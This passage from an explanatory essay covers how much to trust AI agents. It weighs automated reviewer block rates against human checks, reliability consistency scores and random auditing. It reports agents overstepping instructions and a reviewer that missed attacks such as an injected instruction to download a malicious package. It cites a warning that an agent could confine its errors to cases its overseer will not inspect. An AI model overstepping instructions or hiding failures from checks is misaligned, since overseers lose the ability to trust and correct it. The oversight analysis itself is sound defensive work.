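Adding an automated reviewer to the checking example shows how much this decision matters. If an agent takes a harmful action once in 100 cases, and a careful human check again catches every failure, human checks are worthwhile only when the reviewer blocks less than about 80% of harmful actions. At a block rate of 70%, about 1 in 330 cases remains harmful, which is enough to justify human checks. At 89%, the rate falls to about 1 in 900, and they are no longer worthwhile.

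Anthropic's own figures, 89% and 83%, are both above that line, but the second only just. It comes from a test, described in Anthropic's post on how it built the reviewer, in which an earlier version missed 17% of 52 real actions where an agent had overstepped its instructions. With so few actions, that version's true block rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 91%, so it may have been below the line. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

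Willison accepts that automated review is better than constant human approval, but doubts that it could stop every attack. For example, it might miss a test procedure that tells the agent to download a malicious package. Willison prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm. This limits the damage from a failure, so it matters less whether anyone's trust is accurate.

### Will past reliability continue?

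Calibrated trust, a sensible rate of checking and confidence in an automated reviewer all depend on the assumption that a machine's past reliability predicts its future reliability. This assumption is safer for a pump controller that stays the same for years than for an AI agent. When Anthropic published a comparison of its automated reviewer with OpenAI's equivalent, OpenAI had already released a new version that could change the results.

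An agent can also behave inconsistently when it has not been updated. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on two sets of tasks and found that reliability had improved only slightly despite large recent gains in capability. They examined whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task, and whether it handles small changes, such as a request to "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription".

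Their score for consistent outcomes uses p, the share of attempts at a task that succeed, and averages this quantity over all tasks:

(2p − 1)²

Two agents could each succeed 80% of the time across ten tasks. One always succeeds at eight tasks and always fails at the other two, so it scores 1. The other succeeds in 80% of its attempts at every task and scores 0.36. A user of the first agent can learn which two tasks to do by hand, but a user of the second can learn only its average success rate, however long they work with it.

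A record of checked cases may also be a poor guide to unchecked ones. Mitchell and colleagues warn that an agent able to predict what its overseer will not inspect could confine problems to those cases. People would then judge the agent by the cases where its errors are rarest.

Even an accurate record takes time to build. In the checking example, a user needs about 1,500 cases in a row without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 500. At 100 cases a week, that takes 15 weeks, and the maker may have updated the agent several times by then. A new kind of task also requires a new record, because 1,500 successful edits to a web page reveal little about how the agent will handle a database.

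Random checks offer some protection even when the failure rate seems too low to justify checking every case. A user who checks one case in ten spends an average of 0.1 units per case on checking. If an update raises the failure rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 50, these checks will catch a failure after about 500 cases on average. A user who never checks will find out only when the damage becomes visible.
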